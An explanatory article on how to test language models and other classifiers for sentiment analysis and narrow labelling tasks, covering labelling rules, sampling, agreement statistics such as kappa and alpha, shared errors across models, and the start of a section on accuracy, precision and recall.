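# Can language models be relied on for sentiment analysis and other narrow classification tasks? How to test them and what the tests show

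## What a narrow classification task is and how a language model does it

Text classification means giving a piece of text a label from a list fixed in advance. Email providers sort mail into spam and not spam, shops sort reviews into positive and negative, support desks send each message to a department, and online platforms separate harmful posts from harmless ones. For decades, programmers trained a separate small program for each of these jobs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do many of these jobs from written instructions alone. Since September 2026, several companies have also offered models that only choose among listed answers.

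A narrow classification task is to give each text one or more labels from a short, fixed list. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers, divides each case into three parts: the information supplied (*s*), the question (*q*) and the set of allowed outcomes (*C*). A classifier assigns each outcome in *C* a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the outcome with the highest probability. Some classifiers return only the label.

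### One message, several tasks

Many such tasks can be applied to the same text, and each gives it a different kind of label. Here is an invented example, a message to a city council: "The new tram is lovely, quiet and on time. But the ticket machine at Mill Road has swallowed my coins twice this week. Please refund me, and bring back the conductors."

| Task | Question | Allowed labels | Label |
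|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the whole text | What feeling does the message express overall? | positive, negative, neutral | open to dispute |
| Sentiment towards a named thing | What feeling does it express about the tram? | positive, negative, neutral | positive |
| Sentiment towards a named thing | And about the ticket machine? | positive, negative, neutral | negative |
| Topic | What is the message about? | transport, housing, parks, taxes | transport |
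| Intent | What does the sender want done? | refund, timetable, praise, other | refund |
| Stance | Is the sender for or against having conductors? | for, against, no position | for |
| Harmfulness | Does the message threaten or abuse anyone? | yes, no | no |

Sentiment differs from stance, because a writer can support a proposal in angry words or oppose it in cheerful ones. For example, "I am furious that they sacked the conductors" is negative in feeling but supports the conductors. "Neutral" is a hard label to apply because people use it for texts with no feeling in them, texts whose praise and blame roughly cancel out, and texts whose feeling they can't make out. A bare timetable could be called neutral for the first reason and the tram message for the second. "Profit fell by a third" has no emotional wording, but an investor would call it negative.

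Researchers test classifiers on public datasets that cover a wide range of narrow classification tasks. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gathered 37 of them in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. IMDB's film reviews are classified as positive or negative, while SST-5 has five grades of sentiment. Banking77 sorts bank customers' questions into 77 intents, and CLINC150 has 150 intents plus an option for requests that fit none of them. A moderation set from OpenAI is multi-label, meaning that a message can belong to several of its eight categories of harm at once, so the researchers posed it as eight yes-or-no questions.

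A task with few labels can still be hard. One dataset in the same collection has only two labels, for whether a clause in a German consumer contract is void, but choosing between them requires considerable legal knowledge. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the manual for a model described below, recommends questions that a highly knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. It advises splitting any that would take longer into several such questions and combining the answers with ordinary code.

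### Written answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The most familiar way to classify text with a language model is to ask it for the label. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, sorted social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Their prompt held the question, a short description of each emotion, an instruction to reply with the name of the emotion only, and the post. A small program accepted a reply only if it named exactly one of the four emotions. With a prompt that strict, replies rarely failed the check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna failed 9 times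 in 50,532 requests, and the much smaller open model Qwen3.5-2B failed 6 times. The researchers rightly counted those failures as errors, since leaving them out would overstate the models' accuracy.

Looser prompts produce messier text. One recorded example in Jevals' explainer *What is Jev?* (2026) uses a support ticket about a payout that had bounced three times in a week. When asked four questions about the ticket in one prompt, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash returned a bulleted list with bracketed remarks after some answers. The list is easy to read, but a program needs rules to extract the answers from it.

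Developers can rule out malformed answers with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break a required format. This secures only the form of the answer. Rafe and Das (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that constrained decoding does not turn the answer into a probability a program can rely on. If the prompt also asks for a confidence figure, the model generates that figure as text too, so a claim such as "90% confident" has to be checked like any other output.

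A model that writes its answer can also give the same text different labels on different runs, because many services pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, removes that source of variation. Writing also takes time, especially when the model generates reasoning before the label. Rafe and Das allowed one model up to 8,192 tokens for that.

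### Next-token probabilities

A program can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible first word of its answer, without having the model write the answer. Suppose the prompt offers two answers, A for positive and B for negative, and asks for the letter only. The model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.15, and everything else in its vocabulary a combined 0.25. The program keeps the probabilities of the two allowed letters and divides each by their sum, 0.75, which gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

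Deußer and colleagues used this method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They assigned every option a single-token code: capital letters for lists, "Yes" and "No" for binary questions, and digits for grades. One pass through the model gave the probabilities of all the codes, which the program then rescaled.

Rescaling hides how much probability the model put on tokens other than the labels. A model that put 0.003 on A, 0.001 on B and 0.996 on other tokens would come out at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. That looks like a fairly clear answer, even though almost all of the probability was on other tokens, perhaps ones that begin a refusal or an explanation. It therefore helps to record the total probability on the labels before rescaling. In the study by Deußer and colleagues, this total had a median of 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and it was at least 0.93 for 99% of questions,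 so rescaling discarded little.

Codes are useful because labels are often longer than one token. "Very negative" takes at least two, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens puts longer labels at a disadvantage. In a side experiment, Piccolo and colleagues scored the label words themselves, using both the sum of the tokens' log probabilities and the average per token. Codes can also mislead. Deußer and colleagues used numbers as codes in an early version of their test, but the code "36" conflicted with a question about the element with atomic number 36, so they switched to letters.

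The method also needs access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has all of them, but some hosted services return only some. The interface to GPT-6 Luna, for example, gives only the probability of the chosen answer, so Piccolo and colleagues could not score labels with it.

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers rather than generating text. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it. It can also summarize the text in a single vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version.

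To make a classifier, a developer adds a small layer, called the classification head, to the language model. For three labels, the head has three rows of 768 weights. Each weight in a row is multiplied by the matching number in the text's vector, and the products are added to give one label's raw score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0 for positive, neutral and negative become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10.

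The head's weights start out random, so its output is useless. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on labelled examples of the task. For each example in a batch, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. In the case above, the loss is 0.31 if the correct label is "positive" and 2.31 if it is "negative". The program then adjusts the weights, usually those of the encoder as well as the head, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

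Piccolo and colleagues did this with two multilingual encoders on ten datasets, whose training parts ran from 1,305 to 24,802 texts. They gave rare emotions more weight in the loss. Fear made up 2.3% of the texts in the largest dataset, so each fear example had roughly eleven times the weight it would have had in a balanced set. They stopped training once the score on a separate validation set had failed to improve five times in a row, and they repeated every run from three random starting points because results vary with the starting point.

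The resulting classifier is small and quick, but it can only assign the labels it was trained on. Adding a department or splitting "neutral" in two requires more labelled texts and another round of training, as *Jev in the Wild* (2026) notes of supervised classifiers in general. Older methods that need less computation work on the same principle. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, still begins every text classification problem with a bag of words, which is a count of how often each word occurs, and a simple statistical model that uses those counts. This method can't distinguish "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog", but that often doesn't matter for spam. Trying it first helps show whether the task needs a language model.

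Zero-shot use means giving a model instructions but no labelled examples of the task. The model may still have seen such examples in training. Piccolo and colleagues call their hosted models zero-shot only with respect to their own task and datasets, because nobody outside the companies knows the training data. One open model that Rafe and Das tested had been trained on the training portion of CLINC150, so its score on that benchmark is not a zero-shot score, even if the prompt contained no examples. Users still need labelled texts to test a model zero-shot.

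### Typed-decision models

In mid-September 2026 TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released Jev, a language model that writes no text. The developer declares the type of answer beforehand, and the model returns a probability for each allowed answer. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, had helped develop the methods for training models to follow instructions at OpenAI. His *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) names the category after "System 1", psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) prefers "decision models", but "typed-decision model" is the most exact name.

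A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text or record to judge, and any number of questions about it. A Choice question offers up to 255 named options, each with an optional description. A Score question offers between two and ten ordered levels. A Noul question returns the probability that a statement is true. Jev answers all the questions in parallel and independently. For the bounced payout, Jevals recorded 0.97 for the billing team, 0.89 for a reply being due that day, 0.66 for "frustrated" on a four-step scale and 0.07 for a refund request. Jev took 0.45 seconds to answer, while Gemini took 1.38 seconds to produce its bulleted list.

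Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it cannot return a department that is not on the list. It can still return the wrong one. If no listed option fits, the listed options' probabilities still add up to 1, so the list needs an "other" or "none of these". The same holds for rescaled next-token probabilities and for a fine-tuned encoder.

Rivals followed within weeks. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1, which Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, covered on 13 October, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a similar service, built on GPT-6 Luna, on 22 October. By then there were open versions as well. Rafe and Das tested seven models from five open families, and these differ a good deal inside:

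- Laya is an encoder with 421 million parameters in its English version. It scores each option at a marker placed in the input.
- Kev adds a small set of extra trained weights and a "pointer head", which scores the options, to the open model Qwen3.5.
- Decider-2b, also built on Qwen3.5, reads the scores of the option letters. This is the next-token method, applied to a model that has had special training for it.

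Piccolo and colleagues therefore define the class by its interface, not by its mechanism. TypeSafe AI has not published how Jev works. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) inferred from 10,000 test calls that Jev is an ordinary language model that processes the state once, handles each question in a separate branch and ends in a layer that outputs probabilities. Hume calls much of this speculative.

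Limited evidence from two comparisons by Piccolo and colleagues suggests that the format itself provides faster answers and a probability for every option, but not better labels. OpenAI's decision service matched the quality of GPT-6 Luna, the model it runs on, at a fifth of the median response time. An open decision model built on the same base as Qwen3.5-2B clearly beat Qwen3.5-2B, but the researchers credit its training, which included learning to reproduce a larger model's outputs. TypeSafe AI also trains Jev to give well-calibrated probabilities, so that answers given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, but independent tests have found that its probabilities match its actual accuracy unevenly.

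### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and users send it texts over the internet. This distinction is separate from the four methods, since both models that write and typed-decision models can be open-weight or hosted. The term "open-weight" doesn't cover the training data, which developers often leave undocumented.

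Running a model locally keeps the texts on an organization's own computers, which can be reason enough to choose a local model for medical notes or personnel files. OpenAI lets customers of its hosted decision service have texts processed in the US or the EU, but the texts still leave the customer's computers.

Cost is a weaker argument for local models than it used to be. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and output is free, so a million requests of 200 tokens each cost $8.40. Deußer and colleagues sent it 346,009 requests for under $10. With a local model, you pay for hardware and staff time, and an idle processor costs as much as a busy one. Small models reduce these costs. The smallest model described in *Beveridge* (2026), an open family of typed-decision models, has 0.4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Larger local models can be slow on modest machines. In *Typedbench*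 (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), the bigger Kev models needed several seconds per request as the number of options rose towards 255, while Jev's response time hardly changed.

The strongest reason to run a model locally is that its owner can keep it from changing. A test result applies to one version of a model, and a provider can change a hosted model after the user has tested it. Rafe and Das note that the name "jev-latest" moves to new versions without notice, so they requested version 1.13.0 by number. Version 1.14 has since come out (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). Requesting a numbered version helps only as long as the provider keeps offering it.

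Downloading a model does not ensure that later tests use the same version either, unless someone records which copy it was. The developers of Nimble-9B, one of the open models that Rafe and Das measured, updated its main download on the same day the two researchers fixed their copy by its unique revision code. The prompt, software and numerical precision also need to be fixed and recorded, since each can change the output.

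### Five meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether a classifier is reliable may be asking about any of five properties, and each needs its own test.

The simplest measure is correctness, which is how often the model's label matches the reference label it is scored against. People usually supply the reference labels, but some of the ones Rafe and Das used came from another model or from the hashtags on a post, and matching a hashtag is a weak form of correctness.

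Repeatability means that a model gives the same text the same label each time. Rafe and Das sent every set of questions to Jev three times, and a smaller set five times, to learn how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

A classifier's answer should also stay the same when the input changes in ways that don't affect the correct label. Piccolo and colleagues worded each question four ways and arranged the options so that each emotion appeared once in each position. Sharma and colleagues added typos, odd capitalization and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

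Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A program can safely act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person only if the model is well calibrated.

The last property is stability as the texts change. Customers may start writing about a new product, or complaints may double after a price rise, so that the classifier receives texts unlike those it was tested on. Piccolo and colleagues simulated such a change by running each fine-tuned encoder on the datasets it had not been trained on. Sharma and colleagues did so by raising the share of angry messages to 80%.

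A classifier can be repeatable, unaffected by typing errors and well calibrated without using the text at all. Suppose 60% of the messages in a test set are negative, and a classifier returns "negative, 0.60" for every message. Its answer never changes, and its stated confidence matches its 60% accuracy. If the share of negative messages then falls to 40%, its accuracy falls to 40% and its stated confidence is too high. Real models can also be strong on one of these properties and weak on another, in less obvious ways. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev applied a written rule for ticket priority better than the open typed-decision models did, but that its accuracy changed more than theirs when the researchers reworded the rule.

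## Writing the labelling rules and building a test set

To measure correctness you need reference labels, and the score can't be more trustworthy than they are. If two careful people give the same message different labels, a model that sides with one of them is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Much of the work of testing a classifier therefore comes before anyone runs a model:

1. Write the labelling rules, which researchers call a codebook.
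2. Draw a small random sample of the texts the classifier will handle, and have at least two people label it separately, with only the written rules to guide them.
3. Measure how often they agree, read the texts on which they differ, and repair the rules.
4. Repeat with fresh texts until better wording stops removing disagreements.
5. Draw a new random sample as the test set. Have at least two people label every text under the final rules, and a third settle the differences.

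The labellers work separately because people who discuss hard cases develop a shared understanding that the model doesn't get unless someone writes it down. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ruled out such discussions for this reason when they compared human and model labellers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

### The rules

Good rules give each label a definition, a list of what to include and exclude, a decision for borderline cases and a few labelled examples. A definition alone is rarely enough. "Negative: the writer is unhappy" doesn't settle how to label the message about the tram and the ticket machine, because its writer is happy about one and unhappy about the other. One rule could be to label by what the writer wants done, which would make the message negative. That suits a council looking for complaints, but one that wants a picture of public mood might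 add a label for mixed feelings. The rules should also specify which sense of "neutral" applies.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much such repairs help. One of their tasks came from a study of the advice that US officials gave in Cold War crises. Labellers had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Three people labelled 100 texts, and their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Their agreement rose to 0.64 with longer rules that had clearer definitions, guidance for texts that mix politics and war, and four example texts.

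The three had already labelled the same texts once, which may account for part of the gain. Crowd workers, people paid online to do small tasks, provide a cleaner test because they were seeing the texts for the first time. Those given the longer rules disagreed with each other less than those given the short ones. They also agreed with the original three slightly more often, 66% of the time compared with 60%, but that difference could be chance.

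Several recent models also improved with the longer rules, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small, older open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Anyone planning to run a small model should therefore check that it can apply the rules that people use.

The rules also raised agreement with the human labels more than other parts of the prompt did. The researchers ran seven open-weight models on 64 versions of each prompt, switching six components on and off. Explicit classification rules raised agreement by about 3 percentage points. A list of keywords and alternative names for the label added 1.6 points, assigning the model a role added 1.3, and asking it to reason step by step added 0.6.

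### Drawing the sample

A test score measures how well a classifier does on the kind of text in the test set. A test set meant to estimate how it will do on next month's support tickets should be a random sample of recent tickets, including the dull, garbled and off-topic ones. The number of tickets needed depends on how precise the score has to be.

Hand-picked texts tend to be clearer than real ones. For *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 100 sentences, 25 for each of four tasks. They gave the sentences to 33 people, most of them with doctorates, and to eight model set-ups. One sentiment item begins "I hate everything about this product". People agreed well with each other on sentiment, and the models agreed with each other even more. Both did poorly on sarcasm. These results may not hold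 for real messages, many of which are less plain than sentences written to show a particular feeling.

Random sampling works poorly when a category is rare. If 2% of messages contain a threat, a random sample of 500 will hold about ten threats, too few to judge what share of threats the classifier finds. You can instead oversample the rare category and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a council has 100,000 messages, and a keyword search picks out 2,000 that may contain threats. You draw 300 messages from those 2,000 and another 300 from the other 98,000. The labellers find 150 threats in the first sample and 3 in the second.

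Each text's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of texts drawn from that group. A keyword match stands for 2,000 / 300 = 6.7 messages and any other message for 98,000 / 300 = 327. The estimated number of threats is then 150 × 6.7 + 3 × 327, or about 1,980, which is 2% of all messages. Without weights, the estimate would be 25.5%. Every score computed on the test set needs the same weights. In this example, about half of the threats lie outside the keyword matches, so a test set drawn only from the matches would miss them. That half of the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three texts, and drawing more texts from the messages without a keyword match would help.

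*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) used the same method on companies' annual reports. It sorted 165,596 reports into 78 groups by year and length, drew 200 from each, and weighted each sampled report by its group's size divided by 200.

The texts used to choose the prompt can't also serve as the test. Suppose ten prompts would each get 65% of texts right in the long run. On 40 texts, luck typically moves a score by about 7.5 points. If the ten prompts' luck were independent, the highest score would be about 77% on average, even though no prompt is better than the others. The scores usually rise and fall together somewhat, so the real inflation is smaller. The texts that exposed problems in the rules also have to stay out of the test set, since the rules now fit them especially well. If someone studies the errors on the test set and then changes the prompt, the next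 test needs new texts, because the old ones have been used for tuning.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two people gave the same label. It is high for uninteresting reasons when one label is common. If two people each call 95% of messages harmless, choosing at random, they will still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

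Chance agreement is the share of texts the first person gave a label multiplied by the share the second person gave that label, summed over all the labels. Kappa is 0 when two people agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* (Rashid, White and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled 210 Reddit posts as positive, neutral or negative. They agreed on 124 posts (59.0%), and kappa was 0.344. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the expected chance agreement, (0.590 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.375, or about 37.5% of posts. The experts' actual agreement was 21.5 percentage points higher, which is 34.4% of the 62.5 points possible above chance.

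Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead, and it can handle any number of labellers, including cases where some of them skipped some texts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same text differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random from the labels on all the texts. For ordered labels, such as grades from one to five, alpha can count a difference of one grade as a smaller disagreement than a difference of three.

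Neither raw agreement nor a chance-corrected measure such as kappa or alpha makes sense without the share of each label. Two tasks in the study by Nakamura and colleagues had almost the same raw agreement, 88.0% for whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy and 88.7% for whether a Chinese state-media video was about Western dysfunction. Alpha was 0.73 for the loan conditions and 0.39 for the videos. Calculated from these figures, the disagreement expected by chance was about 0.45 for the loan conditions and 0.19 for the videos, because very few videos were labelled "yes". When a label is rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha considerably. It is best to report raw agreement, kappa or alpha, and the share of each label together.

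Content analysts usually look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Only one of the 14 tasks in that study reached 0.80, and two more fell between 0.667 and 0.80.

### Sentiment in posts about weight in pregnancy

Rashid and colleagues collected their posts by searching Reddit for 144 phrases, such as "baby weight". After removing irrelevant posts, they had 600 posts and 15,019 comments. They randomly drew the 210 posts for labelling from within groups defined by forum and period. The experts had to judge the writer's overall emotional tone. The study's records contain no tested rules beyond that instruction and no mention of a practice round.

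A third researcher labelled the 86 posts on which the experts disagreed, and the majority label became the reference label. On 10 posts all three chose different labels, so the team left those out of the scoring. Of the 200 that remained, 104 were neutral, 49 positive and 47 negative. The researchers set aside 10 posts as examples for prompts and 40 for choosing the prompt, and tested on the other 150.

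They tested ten models: three hosted ones, five open-weight ones run locally, and two encoders already trained on social-media sentiment. Each matched the reference label on between 61% and 65% of posts. Answering "neutral" every time would have matched about 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the most, 98 of 150, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20B) matched 96, a difference far too small to rank them. Fine-tuning helped one of the encoders, RoBERTa, whose weighted F1 was 0.605 as downloaded and 0.708 afterwards. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results by how common the labels are. The 0.708 comes from a different test design, in which the model trained on 160 of the 200 posts and labelled the other 40, repeated five times.

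Gemini made 52 errors on the 150 test posts, and it erred more often where the experts had disagreed. It mislabelled 29 of the 63 posts that had divided them (46%) and 23 of the 87 on which they had agreed (26%). In one disputed post, the writer was glad about a good glucose test and distressed about weight gain, and the experts split between positive and negative. Calling Gemini wrong on a post like that means little. But the 23 errors on undisputed posts are real shortcomings, at least relative to how these experts read the posts.

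The experts matched the reference labels on 76.5% and 82.5% of posts. Each expert's own label had helped decide the reference label, so these figures are inflated as a human standard for the models.

A second round covered 106 further posts. The experts agreed on 64.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.367, and GPT-OSS now scored higher than Gemini (a weighted F1 of 0.680 against 0.633). The share of negative posts rose from 23.5% in the first round to 55% in the second, although both samples came from the same 600 posts. The second round had an extra check for relevance, which may have changed the mix. The experts may also have labelled as negative some posts they would have called neutral in the first round, and written rules for telling the two apart would have made such a shift less likely. Both models found 56 of the 58 negative posts, but they flagged about four posts in five as negative,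 so a person using them to find distressed writers would have saved little reading.

The researchers also ran GPT-OSS on all 15,019 comments, though nobody had labelled any. It agreed with Gemini on 46.3% of a sample of 1,500 comments, compared with 92.3% of 400 unlabelled posts. A comment's meaning often depends on the post it answers, and neither the prompt nor the test set covered comments, so the test results don't show how accurately the model labels comments.

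### What human labels are worth

The pregnancy study uses the experts' majority label as a working standard. Nakamura and colleagues question whether human labels should serve even as a working standard when people and models disagree. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes-or-no question from each and drew 100 texts at random for each question. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled the texts separately, as did 13 models, seven of them open-weight. The researchers also had a total of 165 crowd workers label 20 texts from each study.

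On the seven questions where the three people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven questions, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven questions with higher agreement, a model matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other and 66% of the time when they did not. Crowd workers agreed with the three people less than the models did, with an alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33 on the same texts. Those texts included as many contested ones as clear ones, which lowers both figures.

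The researchers conclude that there is little reason to prefer an attentive person's label to a capable model's, but their study design limits that conclusion. They did the labelling themselves and had a stake in the question. Most of the studies had no published labelling rules available, so the researchers rebuilt the rules from the articles, with a language model writing the first draft. They had no training on the tasks and no trial round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Because the labellers agreed with each other at only 0.28, a model that matches them has not shown much.

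With the original, more detailed rules for three other studies, the best models still agreed with the original labellers about as well as those labellers agreed with each other (0.44 against 0.45 in one study, and 0.57 against 0.56 in another). Five specialists labelled 20 texts each from two of the 14 studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% on texts where the models differed.

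Models can also struggle with labels that people apply consistently. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on identifying six features of synchronized behaviour, such as singing in unison, in ethnographic texts. People agreed almost perfectly on synchronized singing, with a kappa of 0.92, but the models' average F1 on that feature was only 0.57, so ambiguity can't explain much of their trouble with it. On all six features, the models agreed with each other less than people did. Where people have no difficulty and models do, the test set should use the human label.

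Models can also make mistakes that careful people avoid. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) concerns hostility to immigrants in TikTok comments. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments noted that the model had assumed some were about immigrants when it was unclear whom they were about. The relabelling also showed that the crowd's labels were more trustworthy when they were unanimous. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous labels and 71.8% of those where the crowd had been split.

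It therefore makes sense to keep every person's label, not only the final one, and to score the model separately on texts that people agreed about and texts that divided them. Dropping the divisive texts, as in the pregnancy study, makes a test easier than real use. Scoring them separately also reduces the temptation to correct only the labels that make the model look bad. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 cases in which the best models had differed from the human labels, and found that many of those labels were wrong. The paper did not raise the models' scores, because nobody had looked for human errors among the cases where the models agreed with the labels.

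The choice of labellers also depends on the purpose. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) distinguishes between using a model to stand in for an expert, for a particular group of readers or for a range of opinions. A classifier for void contract clauses needs lawyers' labels, while one that predicts which posts users will find insulting needs users' labels, including where they disagree.

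### Agreement among models as a substitute

Disagreement among models helps to find difficult texts, although their agreement is not a safe substitute for human labels. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the questions that people labelled consistently, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. The researchers suggest using texts on which models disagree to find gaps in the rules, and they also use the disagreement to put bounds on later estimates. Running one model several times works less well than comparing several models. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people and on 11% of the others, but for four of the seven open-weight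 models the difference was too small to be useful.

Combining several models' answers can also improve the labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), the majority vote of three models generally matched crowd workers' labels of harmful election posts better than single models did, though satire remained difficult. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, given long, detailed rules for each category, models follow the rules more faithfully than people do and panels of models can produce the reference labels.

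Agreement between models is good evidence that their labels are right only if the models don't make the same mistakes, and they often do. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models judged why school pupils had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. They agreed with each other well (alpha 0.77), and better than the two human labellers had before settling their differences. But the models' majority vote had a kappa of only 0.57 with the final human labels, slightly below the best single model's 0.60. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors,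 so using better models doesn't solve the problem. A model's agreement with itself isn't enough either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of hard science questions. The answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Labellers sometimes agree only because one label is common. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelling Bengali social-media posts almost always agreed that a post was not sarcastic or hateful, but they never all agreed on a post about the economy.

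The pregnancy study shows how much two models' errors can overlap. Gemini and GPT-OSS were each right on about 65% of the test posts. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been right on about 42% of posts and both wrong on about 12%, so they would have agreed on at most about 54%. On the 400 unlabelled posts they agreed on 92.3%. Unless those posts were much easier than the test posts, both models must have been wrong on many of them.

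Gun explains why agreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose two models each extract a sum of money from a document. Each answer is the true amount, plus an error that both models share, plus an error of the model's own. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the true amount and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors. The size of the shared error therefore doesn't affect the agreement rate, and the same holds for yes-or-no labels.

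Gun tested this on 15,600 of the annual reports by asking whether each one states a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Four open-weight models read the same selected passages under the same prompt. To create reference labels, Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, and he settled the ten cases where they differed. These labels also come largely from models, but those models read the whole report and were asked a direct question.

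When all four models labelled a report as stating a limit, they were right in 138 of 140 sampled reports. When all four labelled a report as stating no limit, they were wrong in 16 of 220. Gun had oversampled reports with loan documents attached, where misses were more common, so the raw 7.3% is too high. After reweighting the sample and including 50 further misses he knew about, the estimate is 5.2%, with a range of 2.5% to 9.2%. Because most reports state no limit, even this small error rate means that all four models missed about one in eight of the reports that do state one.

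All 16 misses came from the software or the prompt, not from four models happening to overlook the same sentence. In five, the software had not selected the passage. In eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of clause, although Gun's own definition did. In two, the limit was a formula, which the software did not count as a number. In the last, all four models found the limit, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break. A fifth model with the same prompt and software would probably have missed most of these too.

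He also changed one shared rule so that limits in attached loan documents counted too. The share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models moved by at most 0.3 points, so agreement alone would have shown almost no change. Kappa rose for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, fell for every pair.

Typed-decision models share errors as well. Gun asked twelve of them, including Jev, a broader question about loan conditions on 500 documents. A typical pair of models both differed from the reference reader on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were still mostly right. All twelve models gave the same answer on about two thirds of the documents, and the reader differed from them on only 11 of those. When Gun read the 11, he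 found seven mistakes by the reader, two by the models and two unclear cases.

People building a test set should read both the texts on which models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. The disagreements are the quickest way to find gaps in the rules, and the sample is the only way to find errors the models share. The people reading the sample need the full texts and the original labelling rules, because the prompt or the selection of passages may have caused those errors. If the test set includes texts from both groups, each group should be weighted by its share of all the texts, or the difficult ones will count for too much.

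## Scoring a model against the labels

To score a model, you run it on the test set and count how often its labels match the reference labels. Suppose a company has labelled 400 customer messages, drawn at random, and 40 of them are complaints. The model flags 50 messages as complaints. Of those, 30 really are complaints and 20 are not, and the model misses the other 10 complaints. A confusion matrix sets out these counts:

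| | Reference label: complaint | Reference label: no complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: complaint | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model: no complaint | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The usual scores each reduce these four counts to one number, so each of them leaves something out.

### From the table to the scores

Accuracy is the share of messages that the model labelled correctly: (30 + 340) / 400 = 92.5%. That is only slightly better than the 90% a program would get by answering "no complaint" every time, which would miss every complaint. Accuracy also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed complaints.

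Precision, the share of flagged messages that are complaints, is 30 / 50 = 60%. Recall, the share of complaints that the model flagged, is 30 / 40 = 75%. Neither means much alone. For example, a model that flags every message has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%.

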